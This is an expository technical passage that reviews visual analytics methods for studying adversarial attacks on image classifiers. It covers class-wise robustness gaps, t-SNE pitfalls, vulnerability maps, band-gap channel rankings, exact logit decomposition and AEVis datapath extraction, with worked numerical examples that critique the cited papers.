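Li and colleagues chose the classes with the most fooled images, which favours classes that the network classified well before the attack. A scene type where the attack fools 70 out of 95 correctly classified images would rank above one where it fools 40 out of 40.

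A sorted list can cover all the classes. The full matrix has 365 × 364 = 132,860 cells for errors, but only 12,298 images were fooled, so at least 90% of the cells must be empty. The analyst could sort the remaining cells by $T_{ck}$, leave out those with only a few images, and draw a small matrix for the classes at the top. This matrix would be the same readable size as Li and colleagues' matrix, but it would not favour the classes that were easiest before the attack.

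### Unequal robustness after adversarial training

Differences between classes are especially visible in networks trained to resist attacks, because these networks still get many attacked images right. According to *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), Benz and colleagues first reported the problem in 2021, when they found that robust accuracy could differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes. *FERD* (2025) credits another 2021 paper, *To be Robust or to be Fair* by Xu and colleagues, with introducing the term "robust fairness". Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by giving weak classes more weight in training and adjusting how strongly the training attack perturbed their images.

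Robust accuracy still differs widely between classes. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD. Its average robust accuracy was 52.12%, but its accuracy on the two weakest classes was only 24.2% and 30.9%. These are classes 4 and 5 in the paper, which would be cats and deer if the numbering starts at one.

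Zhao and colleagues then changed only the training labels. At first, every label gave 80% to the correct class and divided the rest among the other classes. They raised the correct class's share to 95% for the hard classes, which makes the network learn them more strictly, and lowered it to 65% for the easy ones. Robust accuracy rose to 30.2% and 39.1% for the two weakest classes, but the average barely changed, to 52.36%, so comparing the two networks by their averages would miss almost the entire difference.

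Shah and colleagues looked for such gaps in 22 published robust networks. Their score for an image depends on the difference between the probability $p_y$ of the true label and the highest probability of any other label:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\max\{p_y - \max_{j\neq y} p_j,\; 0\}.$$

A class's score is the average of $g$ over its images. Of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, 13 gave cats the lowest score and 10 gave automobiles the highest.

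The method needs no attack, and Shah and colleagues describe the score $g$ as a guaranteed lower bound on the $L_2$ perturbation needed to change the label. This is hard to take literally because the probabilities depend on the temperature, a setting that rescales the logits before softmax. An extreme temperature pushes the score of every correctly classified image towards its maximum of about 1.25 without moving the decision boundary. Shah and colleagues choose the temperature that brings the ranking of the networks by score closest to their ranking by ordinary accuracy. The scores are therefore more useful for comparisons than as distances.

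Shah and colleagues also report that more robust networks tend to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. This may be partly arithmetic, because a network with no robustness scores zero on every class and so has no gap, and doubling every class's score doubles the gap. They also define a version of the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, which avoids this problem by dividing by the average score.

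Shah and colleagues suggest that cats are so often the weakest class because of the data rather than the training, since the pattern recurs across many training methods. Zhao and colleagues also think that the images themselves are the main cause. But their experiment shows that training considerably affects the size of the gap between classes, even if the data largely determines which class is weakest.

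Two cat pictures that an expert found with ATVis illustrate both causes. The expert sorted the images by the number of PGD steps and noticed many cats with a count of zero, which means that the network misclassified them even without an attack. One was image 49940, a poor picture in which a person would struggle to see a cat. An ordinarily trained network usually classified it correctly, but only by a small margin. Image 20070 showed a clear cat, and the ordinary network almost always classified it correctly by a comfortable margin, but the adversarially trained network still got it wrong. The expert recommended better cat pictures after seeing the first image and changes to the training after seeing the second, a distinction that the robust accuracy for cats alone couldn't have revealed.

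### How projections mislead

Most of these tools use t-SNE for their scatterplots, and it is easy to read too much into the result. t-SNE first turns the distances between the network's internal values $h_i$ into probabilities that two images are neighbours. It then looks for positions $u_i$ on the page that give similar probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right), \qquad q_{ij} \propto \frac{1}{1+\|u_i-u_j\|^2}.$$

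This causes several kinds of error:

- **Cluster size.** t-SNE chooses a separate width $\sigma_i$ for each image so that every image has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. Dense groups spread out and loose groups shrink. A wide cluster of attacked cats doesn't mean that the attack affected them in more varied ways.
- **Distance between clusters.** The method pays a high price for separating close neighbours but very little for misplacing images that were far apart anyway. If the cats are nearer to the dogs than to the trucks on the page, this may not be true in the network.
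- **Settings.** The analyst chooses the number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. A low value can break one group into several islands, and a different random start can move the islands around.
- **Separate layouts.** If a tool computes the layouts for original and attacked images separately, their positions have nothing to do with each other. A cluster that appears on the left in one plot and on the right in the other hasn't necessarily moved.

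The last problem affects animations too. AdvEx averages several runs of the projection to reduce random movement. This helps only if the runs line up, since t-SNE can rotate or mirror the plot from one run to the next. AdvEx also offers principal component analysis (PCA), which flattens the data along fixed directions. If the tool keeps the same directions for every ε, movement on the page reflects real movement. Flattening can shrink distances but never increase them, so two images that are far apart in an unscaled PCA plot are also far apart in the network, though two that appear close together may not be.

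Li and colleagues' attacked images clustered by predicted label. This pattern is real but tells the analyst little, because it is largely to be expected. The final layer computes its logits directly from the 512 numbers in the projection, so images that it confidently classifies as dogs must have something in common there. The patches of cats within the dog cluster are more interesting, because nothing in the final layer requires them.

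### Checking a pattern in the original space

The analyst can test such a patch without the projection. For each attacked cat in the dog cluster, the analyst uses all 512 numbers to find the ten nearest attacked images labelled "dog", then counts how many of them are also cats. If cats make up 40% of the images with that label, random mixing would give about four out of ten. An average of eight would confirm the patch, while an average near four would mean the layout had created it. Shuffling the true labels a few hundred times and repeating the count shows how much the average varies by chance.

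To test a claim about distance, such as whether attacked cats moved towards the dogs, the analyst can compute the average position of the unattacked dogs in the 512 dimensions. The analyst can then compare each cat's distance to that position before and after the attack. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) similarly uses t-SNE maps alongside a metric that compares a network's internal values for clean and attacked images. The maps and the metric agreed in two CIFAR-10 networks.

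ATVis builds part of this check into its display. When the user selects an image, the tool finds its ten nearest neighbours in the same class and its ten nearest in other classes, and draws lines to them across the t-SNE plot. A long line means that the projection has placed two neighbours far apart. But ATVis finds neighbours by comparing pixels, so they may share a background colour and little else. Comparing the network's internal values would give different neighbours.

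The expert who examined the two cats found the second among the neighbours of the first, and then a third misclassified cat among the neighbours of the second. He concluded that such images cluster. But this network got many cats wrong, and when errors are common, searching the neighbours of each error will turn up more of them whether or not they cluster. A fair test would compare the error rate among the neighbours of misclassified cats with the error rate for all cats.

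### Weak regions between the test images

A test set contains only some of the images that a network might be given, and it may have gaps where the network is fragile. RobustMap, by Li and Kuang, tries to fill these gaps with a generative model, which turns lists of numbers into new images. It flattens the space of all such lists, called the latent space, onto a plane and colours each point by how robust the network is expected to be on the image generated there. The user can look for fragile areas and generate new test images from them.

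The colours show a second network's predictions, not the results of attacks, so the map is only as reliable as those predictions. It also depends on the projection and on whether the generated images are realistic. Li and Kuang designed their projection to lose less information, but flattening a high-dimensional space always loses some. Before treating a fragile area as a weakness of the network, an analyst should generate a batch of images from it, check that they look like their intended class, and find their smallest ε with a real attack.

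## Ranking neurons by how strongly an attack affects them

After choosing an image pair, the analyst can look for the channels in the last convolutional layer through which the attack changed the prediction. The simplest way is to sort the channels by how much their activation changed, much as Zhang and colleagues do. Li and colleagues object that such a change has no link to anything visible in the image. They propose one ranking that compares the area where a channel is active with the area where the attack does damage, and another that compares the channel's contributions to the original class and to the wrong one. Both rankings leave something out, as the arithmetic of the network's final layer shows.

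### Mapping where the attack does damage

A vulnerability map shows which parts of the attacked image change the prediction when pasted into the clean one. The tool builds it as follows:

1. Make a copy of the clean image $x$.
2. Replace a small square, centred on pixel $(i,j)$, with the same square from the attacked image.
3. Run the network on this hybrid image, $x^{(i,j)}$, and record the probabilities of the original class $y$ and the wrong class $t$.
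4. Move to the next pixel and start again from a fresh copy.

This gives two maps, one for the fall in the original class and one for the rise in the wrong class:

$$B(i,j) = p_y(x) - p_y\big(x^{(i,j)}\big), \qquad A(i,j) = p_t\big(x^{(i,j)}\big) - p_t(x).$$

Suppose a network gives a clean picture a 90% probability of "cat" and 6% of "dog". If pasting in a square from the attacked face changes these to 55% and 38%, then at that point $B$ is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and $A$ is 0.38 − 0.06 = 0.32. The algorithm that Li and colleagues print reverses both subtractions, which contradicts its own comments. Code that follows it literally will give negative values on the face, and selecting the highest values will then highlight the harmless background.

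By default, the tool highlights the 20% of pixels with the highest values, and the user can change this share with a slider.

The maps take a lot of computation because each pixel needs its own run of the network. A CIFAR-10 image needs 1,024 runs, which took about 3 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.3 seconds on a graphics card. For 266 Places365 images of 224 × 224 pixels, Li and colleagues needed 13,346,816 runs and about 3 hours, roughly 40 seconds per image. They stored the results so that each map would appear almost instantly. Moving the square two pixels at a time cuts the total to about 3.3 million runs, a quarter as many, and barely changes how the maps look.

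A more serious limit is that the method tests one square at a time. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 10 higher than the logit for "dog", and each of four attacked squares would reduce this lead by 3. With only these two classes, one square lowers the probability of "cat" from 99.995% to 99.91%. Two lower it to 98%, three to 73% and four to 12%. All four squares matter, but each alone changes the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the map would be almost blank. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest pasting in random combinations of squares and sharing the change equally among them. Recording logits instead of probabilities would also help, since each square in this example would then score 3.

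Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, start from the attacked image, remove the perturbation from one 13 × 13 square at a time, and measure how far the true class's logit recovers and the wrong class's logit falls. If one effect is more than twice the other, they label the square by the larger one, as mainly suppressing the true class or mainly promoting the wrong class. In an image of a badger that the network took for a computer, most squares mainly promoted "computer". Because the squares don't overlap, an image needs only a few hundred runs of the network.

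Pasting a square and removing it can give different results. Pasting shows what the square can do alone, while removing it shows what the attack loses without it. If any one of three squares is enough to change the label, pasting each one reveals all three, but removing just one leaves the label wrong because either of the others is still enough.

Inspecting the perturbation is a poor substitute for either test. Xu and colleagues compared the strength of the perturbation in each square with its effect on the logits, using 5,000 adversarial examples from four attacks. The link was weakest for iterated FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel by a similar amount. $L_\infty$ PGD takes the same kind of step.

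### Matching channels to the damaged area

To compare a channel with the map, the tool needs to know where in the image the channel is active. It computes a receptive-field mask in four steps:

1. Resize the image, for instance from 224 × 224 to 120 × 120 pixels.
2. Enlarge the channel's 14 × 14 grid of activations to the same size.
3. Set every value above a chosen threshold to one and the rest to zero.
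4. Multiply the image by the result, so that only the area where the channel is most active stays visible.

The mask is coarse because each cell of the grid corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels in the original image. It also depends on the threshold, which Li and colleagues let the user adjust. Xu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each channel, at the top 5% of its activations over a whole dataset, so a channel that barely responds to an image gets an empty mask. Keeping the top 5% of activations within each image would give that channel a mask too, and the analyst might try to interpret noise.

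The overlap score divides the area that the mask $M_k$ shares with the highlighted part of the map, $V$, by the total area that they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_k = \frac{|M_k \cap V|}{|M_k \cup V|}.$$

This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. It depends strongly on the size of the mask, as these invented masks show. The map highlights 20% of a 120 × 120 image, or 2,880 pixels.

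| Channel's mask | Mask size | Shared pixels | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the damaged area | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.44 |
| The whole image | 14,400 | 2,880 | 0.20 |
| Random, same size as the map | 2,880 | 576 | 0.11 |
| Small, entirely inside the damaged area | 300 | 300 | 0.10 |

A channel that responds only to a cat's eye, where the attack does damage, scores lower than one that is active everywhere. The score also doesn't measure how much the attack changed the channel, so a channel that responds to the face equally strongly before and after the attack can still rank first.

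### The cat that became a dog

Li and colleagues used the overlap score on the cat image with the smallest perturbation. Both maps highlighted much of the cat's face, and the map for the fall in "cat" also highlighted its feet. From the 25 channels that overlapped most with this map, they picked channel 403. Its activation multiplied by its weight was about the same before and after the attack, so they would not have found it with the band gap, their other measure. But its mask had moved from the face to the feet.

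The same shift appeared in most of the other cat images that Li and colleagues checked. In dogs that the network mistook for cats after an attack, the mask moved the other way, from the feet or lower body to the face. They conclude that channel 403 detects faces in cats and feet in dogs, and that the attack makes it respond to the feature of the wrong class.

Xu and colleagues' measure would pick out such a channel directly. They compute the channel's mask on the clean image and on the attacked image, then average the difference between the masks over many image pairs. A channel whose mask moves from face to feet scores highly even if its total activation stays the same. But a change in the mask doesn't necessarily affect the prediction, and there is reason to doubt that it did in this case.

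### The band gap

The band gap uses whole classes instead of a single image. For each channel, the tool multiplies the pooled activation by the channel's weight for the class, since a strong activation has little effect if the weight is close to zero. It then computes a confidence interval for this product over the images of the original class and another for the wrong class. Drawn across all 512 channels, these intervals form two bands. If the original class has the interval $(L_b, U_b)$ and the wrong class $(L_a, U_a)$, the band gap is

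$$BG = \begin{cases} U_a - L_b & \text{if } L_b > U_a \\ L_a - U_b & \text{if } L_a > U_b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The score is the empty space between the intervals, with a sign that gives the direction. These numbers are invented:

| Channel | Original class | Wrong class | Band gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 |
| Suppressed | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60 |
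| Unaffected | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0 |

The channels of most interest are at the two ends of the sorted list. Li and colleagues put the excited channels on the left when explaining the plot, but put the suppressed ones there in their plane example, so the sign is a safer way to tell them apart than their position.

They chose bands because sorting by the difference between two single images gave less stable results. But they don't give the confidence level, or say whether the interval is for the mean. A confidence interval usually is, and a 95% interval for a mean is approximately

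$$\bar v \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average product, $s$ is its spread from image to image and $n$ is the number of images. Such an interval narrows as $n$ grows. Take a channel with averages of 0.50 and 0.60 and a spread of 0.5 in both classes. With 100 images per class, the intervals run from 0.40 to 0.60 and from 0.50 to 0.70, so the band gap is zero. With 1,000 images, they run from 0.47 to 0.53 and from 0.57 to 0.63, and the gap is about 0.04. The channel hasn't changed, but it has gone from "unaffected" to "excited".

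If the bands are intervals for the mean, they narrow as the number of images grows, so the number of unaffected channels can't be compared between CIFAR-10 and Places365, which has far fewer images per class. An interval containing, say, the middle 90% of the individual images would not narrow this way. It would show a gap only when nearly all the images of one class differed from nearly all those of the other.

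What the gap measures also depends on which images are in the second band. Li and colleagues describe these as images of the wrong class, such as cars when the attack makes the network classify planes as cars. If they are ordinary photographs of cars, the gap measures how the network's response to cars differs from its response to planes, and would be the same for any attack. To measure what an attack did to the planes, the analyst should compute the second band from the attacked planes.

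### The plane that became a car

Li and colleagues' clearest case comes from the band gap. They selected the images of planes that the network mistook for cars after the attack, chose a pair with a large change in probability, and looked at both ends of the sorted list.

The attack suppressed channel 476 the most. Its mask covered the wheels and tail of the clean plane but was empty after the attack. Channel 214, at the other end of the ranking, was inactive on the clean plane but responded to the plane's wheels after the attack. Other planes showed the same pattern. The network thus still responded to the wheels, but through a channel that normally detects car wheels. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020) had similarly suggested that an aeroplane's tyres could easily fool a CIFAR-10 classifier that relies heavily on tyres to recognise vehicles.

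When Li and colleagues examined cars that the network mistook for planes, the two channels changed places, with channel 214 now the most suppressed and channel 476 the most excited. This reversal adds little evidence if the bands come from ordinary planes and cars, because exchanging the two classes would reverse the sign of every gap anyway. The masks are better evidence because the tool computes them from the attacked images. They show that the attack silenced one wheel channel and activated another, but not how much these two channels contributed to the error.

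### Splitting the change in the logits exactly

In many networks, an analyst can work out each channel's share of the change. In a ResNet-18, as Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, describe it, the pooled activations go straight into a linear layer. The lead of the wrong class over the original one is therefore

$$m(x) = z_t - z_y = \sum_k (w_{tk} - w_{yk})\,a_k + (b_t - b_y).$$

The lead is negative while the network prefers the original class and positive once it prefers the wrong one. The attack changes the activations from $a_k$ to $a'_k$ but leaves the weights and constants alone. Subtracting the lead before the attack from the lead after it gives

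$$m(x') - m(x) = \sum_k \underbrace{(w_{tk} - w_{yk})(a'_k - a_k)}_{C_k}.$$

Each channel has one term, $C_k$, and the terms sum exactly to the total change. A term is large only if the attack changed the channel a lot and the channel has clearly different weights for the two classes. A negative term means the channel's change worked against the attack.

Here is an invented three-channel network that labels images as planes or cars. The last column shows each activation multiplied by the weight of the class the network predicted at the time, which is apparently what Li and colleagues plot for a single pair.

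| Channel | Weight, plane | Weight, car | Activation, clean | Activation, attacked | Exact term $C_k$ | Difference in activation × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −3.25 |
| Q | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| R | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.40 |

Before the attack, the logits are 3.75 for "plane" and 0.85 for "car", so "car" trails by 2.9. After the attack, they are 3.5 and 7.9, so "car" leads by 4.4. The total change is 7.3, which equals the sum of the three terms. P accounts for 41% of it, Q for 55% and R for 4%.

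R hardly affected the choice between plane and car, because it has almost the same weight for both and so raised both logits. Sorting by the change in activation would still put R first, because its activation rose by 3. Multiplying by the weight does not fix this, since R still ranks above P in the last column. That column adds up to 4.15, which is the winning logit after the attack (7.9) minus the winning logit before it (3.75). If the two winning logits had been equal, the sum would have been zero even though the label had changed.

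Sorting by the gap is not, in general, equivalent to replacing each channel's clean value with its attacked value and measuring the change in probability, although Li and colleagues write that it is. In the example, replacing only R's value moves the lead by 0.3, while R's gap is 3.4. The overlap score can't distinguish the channels either, since all three might have a mask on the wheels.

Channel 403 looks different in this light too. Pooling discards location, so the final layer can't distinguish a response to the face from an equally strong response to the feet. If the pooled activation stayed the same, the channel's term is zero wherever its mask moved. The activation could also have changed while the products stayed equal, $w_y a = w_t a'$. Substituting this into $C_k$ gives

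$$C_k = -\,\frac{w_y\,(a'-a)^2}{a'},$$

which is negative if the channel counts in favour of "cat". In that case, the channel slightly resisted the change of label. It could have helped the attack only if it counted against both classes. The band gap may therefore have been right to leave channel 403 out, at least as a direct route to the error. The moving mask is still a useful sign that something changed in earlier layers.

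### Using the exact terms

The calculation runs the network once on each image of the pair, whereas a vulnerability map at 224 × 224 pixels needs 50,176 runs. It also extends easily to groups of images. For plane images that the network classifies as cars after an attack, a channel's average term is the weight difference multiplied by the average change in activation. Because each plane image is paired with its attacked version, the analyst can compute a confidence interval for the average change itself. This avoids comparing separate groups, which is a problem with the band gap.

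The same sum can also be split by location. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) did this to show which areas of an image support a class, multiplying each channel's whole grid by its weight and adding up the grids. Applied to the difference between two logits before and after an attack, this method would show channel 403's move as two opposite changes, one at the face and one at the feet, that cancel out in the total. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a related way of following a targeted PGD attack towards the label "sombrero". The attack flipped the prediction at particular locations rather than shifting the whole image evenly. However, each location is a cell in the last layer's grid, which depends on a much larger area of the image, so such a picture doesn't replace a vulnerability map.

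The terms also show whether the change comes from a few channels or many. Yan and colleagues sorted the channels of a ResNet-18 by their weight for the true class, then compared their activations on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. In a normally trained network, clean images strongly activated the channels that counted for their class, while attacks amplified the channels that counted against it. Adversarial training reduced this mismatch, but around 150 of the lowest-ranked channels were still much more active on attacked images. If the change is spread this widely, the top-ranked channel may account for very little of the error. A running total of the sorted terms would show how many channels account for, say, half the change.

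Suri and Evans use the same arithmetic to ask how far a single channel would have to move to change the label by itself. The answer is the original class's lead divided by the difference between the two weights:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{z_y - z_t}{w_{tk} - w_{yk}}.$$

In the example, P would have to fall by 1.45, Q would have to rise by 1.45, and R would have to rise by 29. This measure needs no attacked image, so it doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

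To test the ranking, Suri and Evans built attacks that each targeted one sensitive channel. On an ordinary VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, targeting the most sensitive channel fooled the network on 34.1% of images. Trying the top 16 channels separately raised this to 99.9%, the same as PGD. But these attacks alter the image, which changes other channels too, so their success doesn't show that changing one channel is enough to fool the network. In the adversarially trained networks, the ranking also stopped working after about 400 of the 512 channels, because the remaining channels hardly varied across the dataset, and a small $\Delta_k$ is of little use to an attacker if no image can change the channel by that much.

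All these formulas require a single linear layer after the pooling. Zhou and colleagues converted older networks such as AlexNet and VGG to this form by replacing their final layers and retraining, which usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. However, the converted network may have different weak points from the original. For an unmodified network with several final layers, the analyst has to replace the channel's value and rerun the remaining layers.

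### Grouping similar channels

Even a good ranking leaves hundreds of channels to inspect. Li and colleagues group them by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar channels or groups until a single tree contains them all. They measure similarity by the $L_2$ distance between masks. When the user selects a branch, the tool shows the area its channels share and the total area they cover.

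In the cat example, channel 403 belonged to a branch of three channels that all covered the face before the attack and the feet after it. This branch was part of a larger one with 36 channels. Before the attack, these 36 had no area in common and together covered almost the whole image. After it, they all covered the feet, and none covered the face. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the attack caused many channels to make a similar mistake. Part of the pattern comes from the clustering, which puts channels with similar masks in the same branch.

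For the clean image of a plane, the largest group contained 95 channels with empty masks. Another group of 28 had masks covering the plane's body and wheels, and a group of 17 had masks covering the sky just above it. Li and colleagues call the 95 channels "dead" and exclude them. But one image can't show that a channel is dead, since a channel that detects cat faces should be inactive on a plane. Excluding them also risks missing channels that the attack excites. Channel 214 was inactive on the clean image, so it probably belonged to the excluded group, yet the band gap ranked it as the most excited channel. An analyst should discard a channel only if it is inactive on both the clean and the attacked image.

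The distance measure is also biased toward small masks and can group them even when they have nothing in common. If the masks consist only of zeros and ones, the $L_2$ distance is the square root of the number of pixels that differ. Two masks of 50 pixels on entirely different objects are therefore 10 apart, while two masks of 5,000 pixels that share 95% of their area are about 22 apart. Li and colleagues also tried intersection over union and the distance between the activation grids, but found no clear advantage in either.

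Channels with similar masks can also have opposite effects on the prediction, as the two wheel channels do. Adding up the exact terms within each group would reveal this. For the 28 channels on the plane's body and wheels, the sum would be exactly their combined contribution to the change from "plane" to "car".

### Damage that begins in earlier layers

Li and colleagues' rankings cover only the last convolutional layer, which the disturbance reaches after passing through the rest of the network.

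Coppola and Lee's experiment shows that changes in a few first-layer channels can greatly reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 network, a single one of the 16 channels lowered accuracy by up to 19%. A few sets of three channels nearly destroyed it, though most sets of three had little effect. In a larger network, an EfficientNetV2 trained on ten ImageNet classes, copying four of the 32 first-layer channels from the attacked image lowered accuracy by more than 50%.

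A simple sum can't predict these effects because every later layer transforms the disturbance. Coppola and Lee had to run the network for each combination, and just 16 channels form 560 sets of three. A ranking of the last layer might therefore list dozens of channels that changed only because of the same few channels near the input.

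## Tracing an attack through the layers

In its first layers, a network responds to an original image and its attacked copy in nearly the same way, but by the last layer it gives them different labels. AEVis, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2018 and Cao and colleagues extended in 2020, looks for two changes in between. The attacked image diverges where the network stops processing it like the original, and it merges where the network starts processing it like ordinary images of the wrong class. In the example that both papers use, an attacked panda image diverges from the original and merges with images of guenon monkeys.

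### Choosing the channels to compare

A single layer can have thousands of channels, so AEVis first picks out those that are critical to a prediction. Activation alone is a poor guide. In the sheepdog photograph, the most active channel detected a ball, and a channel for a dog's head ranked second.

Liu and colleagues instead define the critical channels as the smallest set that can produce the original prediction without the others:

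$$F^{opt} = \arg\min_{F_s \subseteq F}\; \big(p(x) - p(x; F_s)\big)^2 + \lambda\, |F_s|^2 .$$

Here $F$ is the set of all channels, $p(x)$ is the original prediction, and $p(x;F_s)$ is the prediction with only the subset $F_s$ active. The first term penalises any change in the prediction, the second penalises large subsets, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Nobody can check every subset, because 1,000 channels have $2^{1000}$ of them. Liu and colleagues simplify the problem in three steps:

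1. They choose channels in one layer at a time, leaving all the other layers intact, and then combine the choices.
2. They replace the choice between keeping and dropping channel $j$ with a weight $z_j$ between 0 and 1.
3. They estimate the effect of all the weights from a single gradient calculation. For each channel they compute $q_j = \mathbf{a}_j \cdot \partial p / \partial \mathbf{a}_j$, its activations multiplied by the rate at which the prediction changes with them. Lowering the channel's weight from 1 to $z_j$ then costs about $(1-z_j)\,q_j$. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the network as a straight line near its current activations.

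Apart from a constant, the problem for a layer with $n$ channels becomes

$$\min_{0 \le z_j \le 1}\; \Big(\sum_j (1-z_j)\, q_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{0.1}{n^2}.$$

As an example, an invented layer has two channels, one for a dog's head and one for a ball, so $\lambda$ is 0.025. For simplicity, each channel has a single activation.

| Channel | Activation | Gradient | $q_j$ | Weight $z_j$, penalty $\lambda\sum z_j^2$ | Weight $z_j$, penalty $\lambda(\sum z_j)^2$ |
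|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Ball | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

The ball channel is more active, but the head channel matters three times as much to the prediction. The solution keeps the head channel in full. For the ball channel, minimising $(0.2 - 0.2z)^2 + 0.025z^2$ gives $z = 0.08/0.13$, or about 0.62.

The last column is there because the 2018 paper gives two different penalties. Equation 4 squares the sum of the weights, while equation 5 sums their squares. The ball's weight falls to 0.23 under equation 4, so an analyst who kept every channel above 0.5 would call the ball critical under equation 5 but not under equation 4. Liu and colleagues say they solve equation 5, so it is the better choice for reproducing their results.

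The shortcuts have drawbacks. Each layer's choice assumes that the other layers are intact, so the combined choice may not give the original prediction. Opposite effects can also cancel. If dropping one channel lowers the prediction by 0.3 and dropping another raises it by 0.3, dropping both appears to leave the prediction unchanged, and the method may leave out two channels that each matter.

If $p$ is a probability, the straight-line approximation is worst for confident predictions. In the other main example in the AEVis papers, the attack made ResNet-101 label a cannon as a racket with a probability of 99.7%. Suppose there were only these two classes, and one channel added 10 to the racket's lead in the logits. Under the approximation, removing this channel would lower the probability by 3 percentage points. The probability would actually fall to about 1.5%.

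Even so, the method worked on the sheepdog as Liu and colleagues had wanted. The ball disappeared from the top five channels, and four of the five detected features such as a dog's ears and head. The other responded to white stripes with dark edges, which made no sense until the researchers looked at more sheepdogs and noticed the white strip between the dark eyes.

The critical channels also depend on the choice of images. For a close-up of a panda's face, they were channels for the face and its details. When Liu and colleagues used a set that included whole pandas, a channel for the black-and-white body was also critical.

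### Comparing one datapath with another

The critical channels and the connections between them form a datapath. Comparing two datapaths is harder than extracting one, because networks often have several channels that do almost the same job. Cao and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 and extracted two almost equally good datapaths for the same picture of a deer. Each contained a different channel for detecting a deer's head. If AEVis included one channel in the datapath for an original image and the other in the datapath for its attacked copy, it would show a divergence unrelated to the attack.

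The 2020 version therefore adds a term that favours shared channels. For the $i$-th image, it solves

$$\mathbf{z}^i_{opt} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{z}^i \in [0,1]^n}\; \big(p(x^i) - p(x^i;\mathbf{z}^i)\big)^2 + \lambda\,|\mathbf{z}^i| + \gamma \sum_{j<i} \big\|\mathbf{z}^j_{opt} - \mathbf{z}^i\big\|_2 .$$

The last term is the distance to the datapaths already extracted, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. If two deer channels are interchangeable, this term penalizes the second datapath for using a different one from the first. Cao and colleagues extract the datapaths one after another because solving for all together often changed some of the predicted labels. They also drop the square from the size penalty, which makes small sets easier to find, and replace the Taylor approximation with gradient descent on the weights. Extraction takes a few minutes.

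The new term pulls datapaths together, so it accounts for part of any similarity between them. Divergence is more convincing because it appears despite this pull. Before trusting a merge, an analyst should check that it still appears with a smaller $\gamma$ and a different order of extraction.

AEVis draws the datapaths as three curves running through the network, with the attacked image's curve between those of the original image and an ordinary image of the wrong class. The gap between the outer curves is proportional to the distance between their datapaths, but the position of the middle curve shows only the ratio of its distances to the other two. An attacked image whose datapath is three units from each of the others would appear in the same place as one whose datapath is half a unit from each. A curve halfway between the outer two can therefore mean that the attacked image resembles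 both classes or neither.

Once the analyst has found a suspicious channel, they can use contribution analysis to trace its causes in earlier layers. The method solves nearly the same problem as before, but selects the smallest set of earlier channels that preserves this channel's activation instead of the final prediction. Cao and colleagues found that using the whole channel gave poor results, because the channel also responds to parts of the picture unrelated to the error. In their example, the relevant earlier channel ranked third when they used the whole channel, but first when the expert selected only the positions affected by the attack. Each query takes about five seconds.

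### How often the pattern appears

Cao and colleagues tested their datapaths against those of distillation guided routing (DGR), an earlier method from Wang, Su and colleagues' *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018). DGR multiplies each channel by a gate that starts at 1, then uses 30 steps of gradient descent to push the gates towards zero while keeping the predicted label the same. On VGG-16, this left an average of 13.5% of the channels. The selection is not entirely reliable. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues found that about 8% of the neurons in DGR's top tenth had been inactive on the original image.

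Wang and colleagues had already reported that the paths of attacked images leave those of the originals in the middle layers and follow the target class's usual paths in the later ones. Cao and colleagues turned this pattern into a strict test on ResNet-101. They attacked each image and, for every class that the network wrongly predicted, drew 20 ordinary images of that class. Each misclassified image thus gave 20 triplets of an original, its attacked copy and a target-class image. For each layer $i$ they computed

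$$\mathrm{diff}(i) = \big\|\mathbf{z}^{adv}(i) - \mathbf{z}^{src}(i)\big\|_2 - \big\|\mathbf{z}^{adv}(i) - \mathbf{z}^{tar}(i)\big\|_2 ,$$

the attacked image's distance from the original minus its distance from the target-class image. A triplet counted only if this difference rose at every one of the last eight layers and reached its maximum at the end.

To get the top-$K$ score, they took the $K$ target images whose datapaths were most similar to the attacked image's and counted the patterns among them. The score is the average count, so it can be as high as $K$. Dividing by $K$ gives the share of these triplets with the pattern. The results for 100 ImageNet classes, with ten images each, were as follows:

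| $K$ | Score, DGR | Score, AEVis | Share of triplets, DGR | Share of triplets, AEVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.042 | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.123 | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.209 | 2.5% | 4.2% |

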